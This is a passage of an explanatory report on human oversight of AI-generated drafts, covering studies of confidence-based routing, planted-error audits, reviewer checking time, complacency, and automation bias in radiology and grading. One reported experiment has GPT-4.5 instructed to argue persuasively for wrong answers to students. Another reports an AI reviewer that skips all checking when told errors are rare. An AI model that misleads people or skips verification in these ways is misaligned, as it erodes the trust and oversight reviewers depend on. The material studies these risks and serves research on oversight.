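Always using people's answers instead of Sonnet's would correct Sonnet's errors on 12.7% of all questions but lose its correct answers on 15.5%. To gain anything, the software has to identify the disagreements in which people are right and Sonnet is wrong.

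The software had only weak clues about which answers were correct. One measure of a clue's quality is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement among the three people scored 0.64. With one rule for Gemini, the software never chose the people, so it missed all 418 corrections they could have made. A related rule for Sonnet chose the people on 83 more questions than a simple comparison of confidence did, which corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

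Sonnet's confident errors were the worst problem. On unsafe household instructions, it gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 questions that people had got right, so the software had no basis for preferring the people's answers. Routing questions by the model's confidence can therefore miss the errors that people are most needed to catch.

Choosing sometimes worked. On the obscure facts, combining Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%. But an organisation would have to know in advance which tasks are like this one, and the best rule for choosing on one dataset was often useless on another.

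A reviewer who reads a draft faces the same choice without the software. When they disagree with the draft, they have to decide whether to trust it or themselves, and knowing the right answer helps little if they defer to the draft.

### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Of two equally accurate models, one may be better at flagging its doubtful answers. To measure how useful this is, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answers. Answers with confidence above a threshold were accepted without review, and the rest went to a clinician.

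Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They wanted to establish with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the final results would be correct. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, but needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
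| Answers sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Final results correct | 82.8% | 85.6% |

With GPT-5.4, clinicians would have to review 96 more answers per 1,000 than with Sonnet 5, and the final results would still be slightly worse. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors. The table implies that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. A buyer comparing only accuracy would see no difference between the two systems. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

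Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinician review would produce a correct result 90% of the time, whichever answers it received. No clinician reviewed the answers, so the final figures depend on this assumption. The researchers also calculated that review would have to succeed at least 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to meet the target, and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If clinicians succeeded 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5 would meet it.

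A constant 90% seems optimistic, because the answers that go to review are to questions that were difficult for the system. If the same questions are difficult for clinicians, as they often were for Shi and colleagues' participants, clinicians will do worse on them than on a random selection.

The size of the gap also depends on the target. Some systems produce only a few different levels of confidence, so the amount of review jumps from too little to too much as the threshold changes. Two other systems were both 66.4% accurate, but the one with the better confidence signal needed review for 61.9% of its answers, against 33.9% for the other, because its nearest usable threshold produced far more reliability than the target required. Comparing systems at several targets avoids being misled by one such jump.

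### When doctors and AI together beat both

Overlapping errors limit what a person and an AI can achieve together, but they don't determine whether the pair does better than its members. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out the conditions for *synergy*, meaning that the pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person first judges alone, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision.

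Suppose the person never abandons an answer that the AI also gave. Then the final decision differs from the AI's only when the two disagree and the person keeps their own answer. The pair gains a correct result over the AI each time the person is right to do this and loses one each time the person is wrong, so it beats the AI if the person is right in more than half of these cases. Similarly, the pair beats the person alone if more than half of the person's switches to the AI's answer correct an error. Campagner and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for synergy, where the pair beats both the AI and the person alone.

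If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first condition needs checking. That condition is also harder to meet, because on yes-or-no questions a more accurate AI is right in most disagreements. A person who keeps their own answer in every disagreement will be wrong more often than right, so they have to be selective about when to keep it.

Campagner and colleagues then examined seven studies in which clinicians made such decisions. The first three columns below come from their results. Readers can use the published counts to calculate the shares of cases on which both were wrong, the shares expected if errors were independent, and the number of times the doctors were right or wrong to keep their own answer.

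| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Kept own answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 20.1% | 12.2% | 71 / 102 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 410 / 649 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 336 / 350 |
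| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 45 / 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 494 / 345 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 954 / 251 |

In all seven studies, doctors and AI were wrong on the same cases more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, though only slightly so for the spinal X-rays. But the size of this overlap doesn't distinguish the studies where pairing them helped from those where it didn't. For bowel lesions, the overlap was twice what chance would produce, and the pair still did better than either alone. For knee scans, the errors were almost independent, and the pair did worse than the AI alone.

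The knee radiologists trusted themselves too much. They disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases, or 87%, but were right in only 202 of them. Shi and colleagues' participants did the opposite and gave up correct answers when they saw the model's.

The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four studies without synergy, and the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI in all three with it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That explanation doesn't fit the knee scan study well, because the radiologists constantly overrode the AI. A simpler explanation may be that good overrides are harder to tell from bad ones when most are bad.

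There are only seven studies, and in five of them the researchers simulated the AI. They therefore influenced which mistakes it made, and those mistakes may not overlap with people's mistakes the way a real system's would. The spinal study used a real system but included only seven surgeons and 12 X-rays.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar split in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions, which is discouraging for having people approve finished drafts. But the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little direct evidence about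 people who review the work of current language models.

### A tool that helped some readers and hindered others

An average over people can hide differences between them, just as an average over tasks can hide differences between tasks. In an earlier British study, 50 professionals each read 180 breast X-rays twice, once with a marking tool like the one in Strigini and colleagues' calculation and once without it. The tool made no significant difference on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether the tool had helped some readers and hindered others.

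The rating for each of the 60 cancers was the share of readers who missed it without the tool. Each reader's score was the share of patients with cancer they recalled for more tests minus the share of healthy patients they recalled. A reader who recalls patients at random would score 0, and one who makes no mistakes would score 1.

With the tool, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), and the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7). This amounts to roughly 32 more decisions to recall a cancer among the weaker readers and 13 fewer among the strongest.

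The tool was least useful on the harder cancers, where readers most needed help. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. The strongest readers working alone caught 40% of the harder cancers, more than the tool did. If they took a missing mark as a sign that nothing was there, they could dismiss a cancer they had correctly suspected.

That explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after seeing where the tool's estimated effect changed. The result for the strongest readers rests on six people and about 90 decisions. People picked for high scores also tend to score lower the next time, because some of them were lucky. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence here, since a reader's rating did not correlate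 significantly with the share of cancers they caught. A new experiment with groups defined beforehand would give better evidence.

A trial with a hospital's average doctors may therefore not predict what happens to its best ones. A hospital that assigns the hardest letters to its most experienced doctor combines the type of reader and the type of case for which Povyakalo and colleagues found the loss.

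### Measuring the overlap with planted errors

Few organisations can run an experiment like Shi and colleagues'. A cheaper method is to insert known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Ghanem uses such *planted errors* to define the *coincident-failure ratio*:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the model's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently of the model

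In the hospital example, the doctors missed 32% of the model's own errors and 20% of the others, a ratio of 1.6. Shi and colleagues planted no errors, but their results give a similar ratio. Committees were wrong on 63.3% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong and on 37.5% of all questions, a ratio of about 1.7.

Planted errors are good for finding out whether reviewers are checking. If someone changes 20 doses so that they contradict the patients' charts, and the doctors catch only two, the doctors are probably not opening the charts. The hospital can repeat the test with similar errors to see whether the doctors' attention drops over time or whether a new screen layout helps. These comparisons need a fair number of errors, because even if doctors miss 20 out of 100, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

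The ratio depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants. With the same doctors and the same model, the ratio would be 6.4 if the hospital planted misspelt names and the doctors missed 5% of them, but 0.5 if it planted very obscure mistakes and they missed 64%.

The ratio also depends on where the hospital plants its errors. The figure of 1.6 assumes that they are spread evenly over routine and complicated letters. If the hospital puts nine tenths of them in complicated letters, where the model makes nine tenths of its own, doctors miss 32% of the planted errors and the ratio is 1. Both ratios are correct, but they show different things. A ratio of 1.6 shows that the model makes more of its errors in the kind of letter where doctors miss more, while a ratio of 1 shows that, within each kind of letter, the model's errors are no harder to find than the planted ones. A hospital that reports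 the ratio therefore has to report where it planted the errors.

Testers can plant only the errors they think of. A tester with the same gap in knowledge as some of Knight and Leveson's programmers, for example, would not have planted the error those programmers made.

The other half of the ratio, the miss rate on the model's own errors, is harder to measure because the hospital knows only which of those errors its doctors caught. To count the ones they missed, somebody has to recheck letters the doctors accepted against the charts from the beginning. An estimate based on the planted errors can be too low, because the doctors may catch more of those than of the model's own. Suppose they catch 80% of the planted errors but only 68 of the model's 100 errors. Dividing 68 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 85 model errors, 17 of them missed, when the doctors actually missed 32.

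## How reviewers decide how much to check

A doctor who spends ten minutes comparing a letter with the patient's chart will find more wrong doses than a doctor who spends one. Doctors are willing to spend longer checking when they expect to find more wrong doses. When a hospital switches to a better model, its doctors may therefore check less, and the miss rate the hospital measured with the old model may no longer apply.

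*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a time-consuming search and calculates how much of it is worthwhile. The calculation assumes that reviewers know how often the model is wrong, but experiments suggest that people often don't.

### Checking as a search

Lijo takes a formula from a 1946 US Navy report on searching. If a draft contains one error and the reviewer looks steadily, with no clue where it is, then:

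chance of finding the error in *V* minutes = 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

Here *k* is the average time the reviewer takes to find a given error, and *e* is about 2.718. If *k* is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. In each extra five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of the remaining errors, which is fewer than in the previous five.

Suppose an error takes ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, but the damage takes 600 minutes to undo if the reviewer misses it. Each error found then saves 590 minutes.

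Let *q* be the model's error rate. After *V* minutes of checking, the share of drafts that still contain an undetected error is *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*). One more minute finds about a fifth of those errors, since *k* is 5, and each one found saves 590 minutes. The extra minute is worth spending if it saves more than a minute on average:

*q* × e^(−*V*/*k*) × 590/5 > 1

This is true as long as the share of drafts with an undetected error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. A reviewer should stop when it falls to that level. If the model's error rate is below 0.85% from the start, checking is never worthwhile.

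In general, the threshold is *k*/(*c* − *R*), where *c* is the cost of an escaped error and *R* the cost of a repair. The best checking time is *k* × ln(*q*/threshold), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a reviewer who knows the model's error rate, the example gives:

| Model error rate | Checking time per draft | Miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 8.5 |
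| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 28% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 5 |

Replacing a model that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time saves the reviewer 11.5 minutes per draft, but just as many errors go undetected. A better model reduces checking time without reducing undetected errors, until its error rate falls below the threshold at which the reviewer stops checking altogether.

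Between those two models, the reviewer's miss rate rises tenfold, which cancels the improvement. Someone who measured a miss rate of 8.5% with the old model and applied it to the new one would expect fewer than one escaped error in 1,000 drafts, but the real number is 8.5. The reviewer's sensible use of time is enough to make the model's reliability inseparable from the reviewer's.

Fewer errors escape if the reviewer can find them faster. If *k* were 2.5 minutes instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.42%. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer would check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and half as many errors would escape.

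The result also depends on who loses time when an error escapes, and Lijo points out that this is often someone other than the reviewer. If the reviewer expects to lose only 60 of the 600 minutes, their own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. They then have no reason to check a model that is wrong 10% of the time, so 100 errors escape in every 1,000 drafts.

### What over-trust costs

Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong only 1% of the time. They check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and miss 85 errors in 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. The shorter check saves 11.5 minutes per draft, which a manager who timed only the reviewers would see as a gain. But the extra missed errors lose 45 minutes per draft, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

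If the reviewer believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, the loss is:

*k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

This holds as long as the reviewer still checks a little. The same formula applies, with *m* below 1, when the reviewer is too suspicious. A reviewer who believes that a model with a 1% error rate is wrong 10% of the time checks for 11.5 minutes longer than necessary. But the extra checking also catches errors, so the net loss is seven minutes. In this example, the loss from trusting a model ten times too much is almost five times the loss from trusting it ten times too little.

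### The evidence needed to stop checking

Organisations have a strong incentive to stop checking. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. Lijo calculates that a firm reviewing every draft at that pace could work at most 3.7 times as fast as before, even if a perfect model wrote the drafts instantly.

To justify not checking, the firm in the earlier example needs good evidence that the model's error rate is below 0.85%. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of finding no errors in a thorough audit of *n* drafts would be 0.9915 to the power *n*, which is just under 5% for 352 drafts. In general, showing with this much confidence that the error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* audited drafts with no errors, so a firm that can tolerate an error rate of only 0.1% needs about 3,000.

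The audits have to find nearly every error. A five-minute check finds 63% of them, so 352 such checks that found no errors would only show that the error rate is below about 1.3%. The audited drafts must also come from the same kind of task as the drafts the firm wants to stop checking.

Ordinary experience is much weaker evidence than this. If a doctor thoroughly checks 40 letters in a morning and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 7% by the same calculation, yet the doctor may well conclude that the model is very reliable.

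### What depends on the search formula

The steady 0.85% comes from the exponential formula. Lijo also tried two other search curves, one where errors get harder to find as the search goes on and one where they get easier. With these, the escape rate changes as the model improves. It also changes if the reviewer stops at the first error instead of always using the planned time. Then the share of drafts that go out with an error rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% when the model is wrong 30% of the time to 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

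The result about over-trust is more robust because it holds for any search curve. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate sees no benefit in checking longer than one who knows the true rate, and so never lets fewer errors through. This still assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs are sound, and that the reviewer uses the whole planned time instead of stopping at the first error.

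Lijo tested the formula on AI reviewers. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from company accounts, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, and stated how often the drafts were wrong.

In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions stated this rate, the reviewer, Claude, missed no errors in 40 briefs. When they stated 3% instead, Claude made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed nine errors. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only because it looked up fewer lines. Warning Claude to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it called the figure unverified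 and then checked nothing.

In 96% of reviews, the AI reviewers looked up either nothing or everything, rather than checking gradually more as the stated error rate rose. They switched from nothing to everything close to the rate at which a full check became worthwhile. Nine lookups also found every planted error, whereas Lijo's formula always leaves some chance of a miss. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether escapes stay constant, and it isn't direct evidence about people, who rarely have the costs written down for them.

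Lijo also reanalyses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Over-trust would produce this pattern, but so would low stakes. Lijo notes that even consultants who knew how unreliable GPT-4 was might have checked little if a wrong answer had little effect on them.

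### Complacency

Psychologists use the word *complacency* for people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seems to be doing its job. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

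For some participants, the system detected a steady share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was.

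The effect of the other tasks fits the search calculation, because a reviewer with other work waiting gives up more for each minute of checking. If each minute of checking takes away two minutes' worth of other work, the threshold in the earlier example roughly doubles, to 1.7%. The effect of steadiness doesn't fit so well, because the calculation considers only the error rate, not whether it varies. Reviewers may settle into a routine when the error rate is steady, and occasional periods with more errors may keep them alert.

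Watching for malfunctions is very different from reading text. But someone who approves a model's drafts between other duties, when the model's error rate is nearly constant, works under both conditions that led to complacency in this experiment.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

People searching pictures tend to miss things that rarely appear, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005. Researchers study this by showing people many images, such as X-rays of luggage or medical scans, and asking whether each contains a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that reducing the share of images with a target from about half to a few percent can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more.

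Extremely rare targets are even easier to miss. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game where players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

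Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how people's judgments change when targets become rare. The results suggest that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Their standard of evidence shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners had no clear advantage over novices.

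The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those comparisons lacked the necessary data.

In Lijo's formula, reviewers miss errors only because they stop looking too soon. The experiments on rare targets suggest that a reviewer can also look at an error and let it pass. A doctor who has read 200 correct letters may notice an unusual dose and assume there is a good reason for it. Some misses may be slips. In one experiment, people who were allowed to correct their previous answer caught their own mistakes, which suggests they had seen the target but answered too quickly.

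Most of these experiments used pictures, and the participants generally knew what they were looking for. An error in a letter could be almost anything, so the effect may not be the same size when people check letters. But a model that gets 1% of its letters wrong produces errors about as rarely as targets appeared in the more extreme experiments.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When asked whether they check its output, 890 people gave usable answers in their own words. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do, and 18% simply said no.

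Some of the reasons people gave resemble the search calculation. These people check work that matters or that might embarrass them, and skip tasks where a mistake would do little harm. Others said checking defeats the purpose, like the respondent who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the answers. They may have learned correctly that the AI was good enough for their purposes, but hardly any will have done close to 352 careful audits.

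Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That saves time but misses errors that look ordinary, like the wrong dose in the hospital letter.

These are people's own accounts, mostly of everyday use, and people may report better habits than they have. The survey also had no questions about how long people check or how many mistakes they find.

### Learning how reliable a model is

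*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people learn a model's reliability from experience. In the third of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. About half then discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

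In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In both groups, it agreed with the student's original answer twice and disagreed twice. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation, and the others received no feedback.

In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The table shows how many students switched from their correct answer to the assistant's wrong one.

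| | Assistant right in first four | Assistant wrong in first four |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Feedback | 67% | 21% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference to whether students followed it. More students followed the assistant that had been wrong every time, but the gap is small enough to be chance. When the assistant disagreed with these students in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They often rejected its false claims, but they didn't become more wary of it by the fifth conversation.

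Four conversations with feedback made students much more cautious about the bad assistant. They also learned to trust the good one, and two thirds of them then let it talk them out of a correct answer. A model's good record is evidence of how often it is right on average, but a reviewer has to find the cases where it is wrong.

People tend to start with high trust and then lose it. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors, without telling participants which one they had. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, participants switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. So a new reviewer may well trust the model too much at first and need to see it fail before they check enough.

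The students couldn't look anything up, and the assistant was trying to mislead them. A doctor is in a better position, because they can open the chart and see whether the letter was right. But this means reviewers get feedback mainly by checking. A doctor who accepts letters unread may hear of no problems for months, whether or not the letters are correct, and so has little chance of discovering that more checking is needed.

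Feedback can also make people less likely to report an error. In the experiments Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every image whether they had been right increased the bias against reporting rare targets by roughly another standard deviation. Most of that feedback confirmed that the image had contained no target. These results are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues if feedback mainly teaches people how often to expect an error. People would then become more suspicious of an assistant that is usually wrong, and less ready to report a problem when problems have been rare.

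### When a model gets worse

A reviewer who has correctly learned a model's error rate can still over-trust the model if it changes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice such a change. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

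The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than doctors working without it. Each recording had only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants who answered wrongly there had agreed with the AI. They therefore missed about 42% of its errors in that block.

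When Schlicker and colleagues asked for general comments afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed a change. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues also tested a common remedy, having people form their own view first, which is meant to make them more willing to overrule the AI. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their decision. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so they could still do the task. But in the last block, only 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first.

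This suggests that the doctors often reached the right answer and then gave it up. Their confidence in their own first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though those answers did not become less accurate. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led the doctors to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

The last block was an extreme case, since no ordinary fault makes an AI wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues also paired each recording in that block with the picture of a different heart sound, as an extra clue that something was broken. The mismatch may have confused people as well as warned them. The blocks always came in the same order, and each group had only 24 people, so the 13-point disadvantage of judging first may not appear in another trial. But there is no sign here that judging first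 protected anyone, and a doctor who ignored the AI would have done better.

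## How a draft influences the person who judges it

A reviewer may have enough time and knowledge to catch an error in a draft and still accept it. A doctor writing a letter from scratch has to look up the dose, but one reviewing a draft only has to decide whether the dose on the page seems acceptable, and can do that without opening the chart. The draft can also make the doctor doubt an answer they already had. Doctors in the heart-sound trial often gave up correct answers this way, and Shi and colleagues' participants corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors when they could see its suggestions.

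### Following a suggestion and missing what isn't there

Automation bias produces *errors of commission*, in which a reviewer follows a wrong suggestion, such as the 5-milligram dose, and *errors of omission*, in which a reviewer overlooks something because the machine's output leaves it out. Suppose the draft letter omits the patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor who compares every statement in the letter with the chart will find the wrong dose but not the missing allergy. To find the omission, the doctor has to start from the chart and check whether everything important in it appears in the letter.

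*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
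|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the X-rays wrong.

Strigini and colleagues' *t* is the gap between a person's failure rates when the machine is wrong and when it is right. By these figures, it is 0.60 for the inexperienced radiologists and 0.37 for the very experienced. With suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time, as in the main part of the experiment, inexperienced radiologists would get about 38% of X-rays wrong. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and *t* stayed the same, they would get about 23% wrong. But *t* might well rise as the radiologists grew complacent.

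The 60-point gap also combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the benefit that correct ones presumably provided, because Dratsch and colleagues compared the two. If inexperienced radiologists had rated 60% of the X-rays correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones would have raised it by 20.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, both with and without it. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times.

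Experience may offer less protection against errors of omission. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the British study of breast X-rays and found that, when readers used the tool, detection of the harder cancers fell most among the six strongest readers. The tool had left most of those cancers unmarked.

Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested this kind of error with a commercial tool, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. Ten readers examined 60 cases without the tool, then again with it six weeks later. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Of those 14, the typical reader caught 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

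Cameras tracked where the readers looked. Their gaze settled on the cancers the tool had missed 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 times per second without it. Each look lasted 0.54 seconds with the tool and 0.56 seconds without it. These differences seem too small to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had caught before. They may have looked at many of these cancers and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

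The same readers became better at dismissing the tool's false alarms. On healthy patients whose X-rays the tool had marked, they made the right decision 39% of the time with it and 21% without it. This was the opposite of what happened with the brain scans. If the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall patients, they would have both missed more cancers and dismissed more false alarms, so the missing marks may not fully explain why they missed more cancers.

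### Why people lean towards the draft

One proposed cause is *anchoring*, people's tendency to start from a figure they have seen and adjust it too little. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that shows how strong this effect may be. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then entered their own mark. The suggestion was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and a fair mark of 2.

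A teacher who kept the suggested mark would be three points away from the fair one. When the suggestion was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away. Nearly half of the error therefore remained, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Anchoring would explain this, but some teachers may have had their own reasons for giving less than 8, and no teachers marked the exercise without a suggestion for comparison.

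Another proposed cause is the effort of disagreeing. Accepting a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means finding evidence and writing something better. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. This fits Lijo's search calculation. But the Greek teachers only had to count the correct answers and type a different number, so effort probably isn't the whole explanation.

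The third is *fluent wording*. Clumsy or contradictory writing is a sign that something may be wrong, but a language model's errors seldom come with that sign. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, calls this the "fluency trap". It is a plausible cause, but testing it would require giving people the same wrong advice in polished and clumsy versions, which the medical trials below don't do.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

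Goulas and colleagues also varied the supposed source of the suggested mark, telling some teachers that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Their marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark under the AI label and 1.4 points under the colleague label. After adjusting for differences such as subject, county and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label.

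The label made no clear difference with the lenient suggestion. Given the uncertainty, an effect of 0.3 points is possible there too, but an analysis of both cases together found that the label mattered more with the harsh suggestion.

The teachers rated AI graders as less able than human colleagues, but the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation is tentative because the teachers gave these ratings after entering their marks and may have been justifying those marks.

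The label had a larger estimated effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These group differences are uncertain, but the results give no reason to assume that people who are comfortable with AI will be better at overruling it.

A reviewer's miss rate may therefore depend on the direction of an error as well as its size. If a hospital tests its doctors only with doses that are too high, it may learn little about how often they miss doses that are too low.

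### Physicians who received wrong advice from a language model

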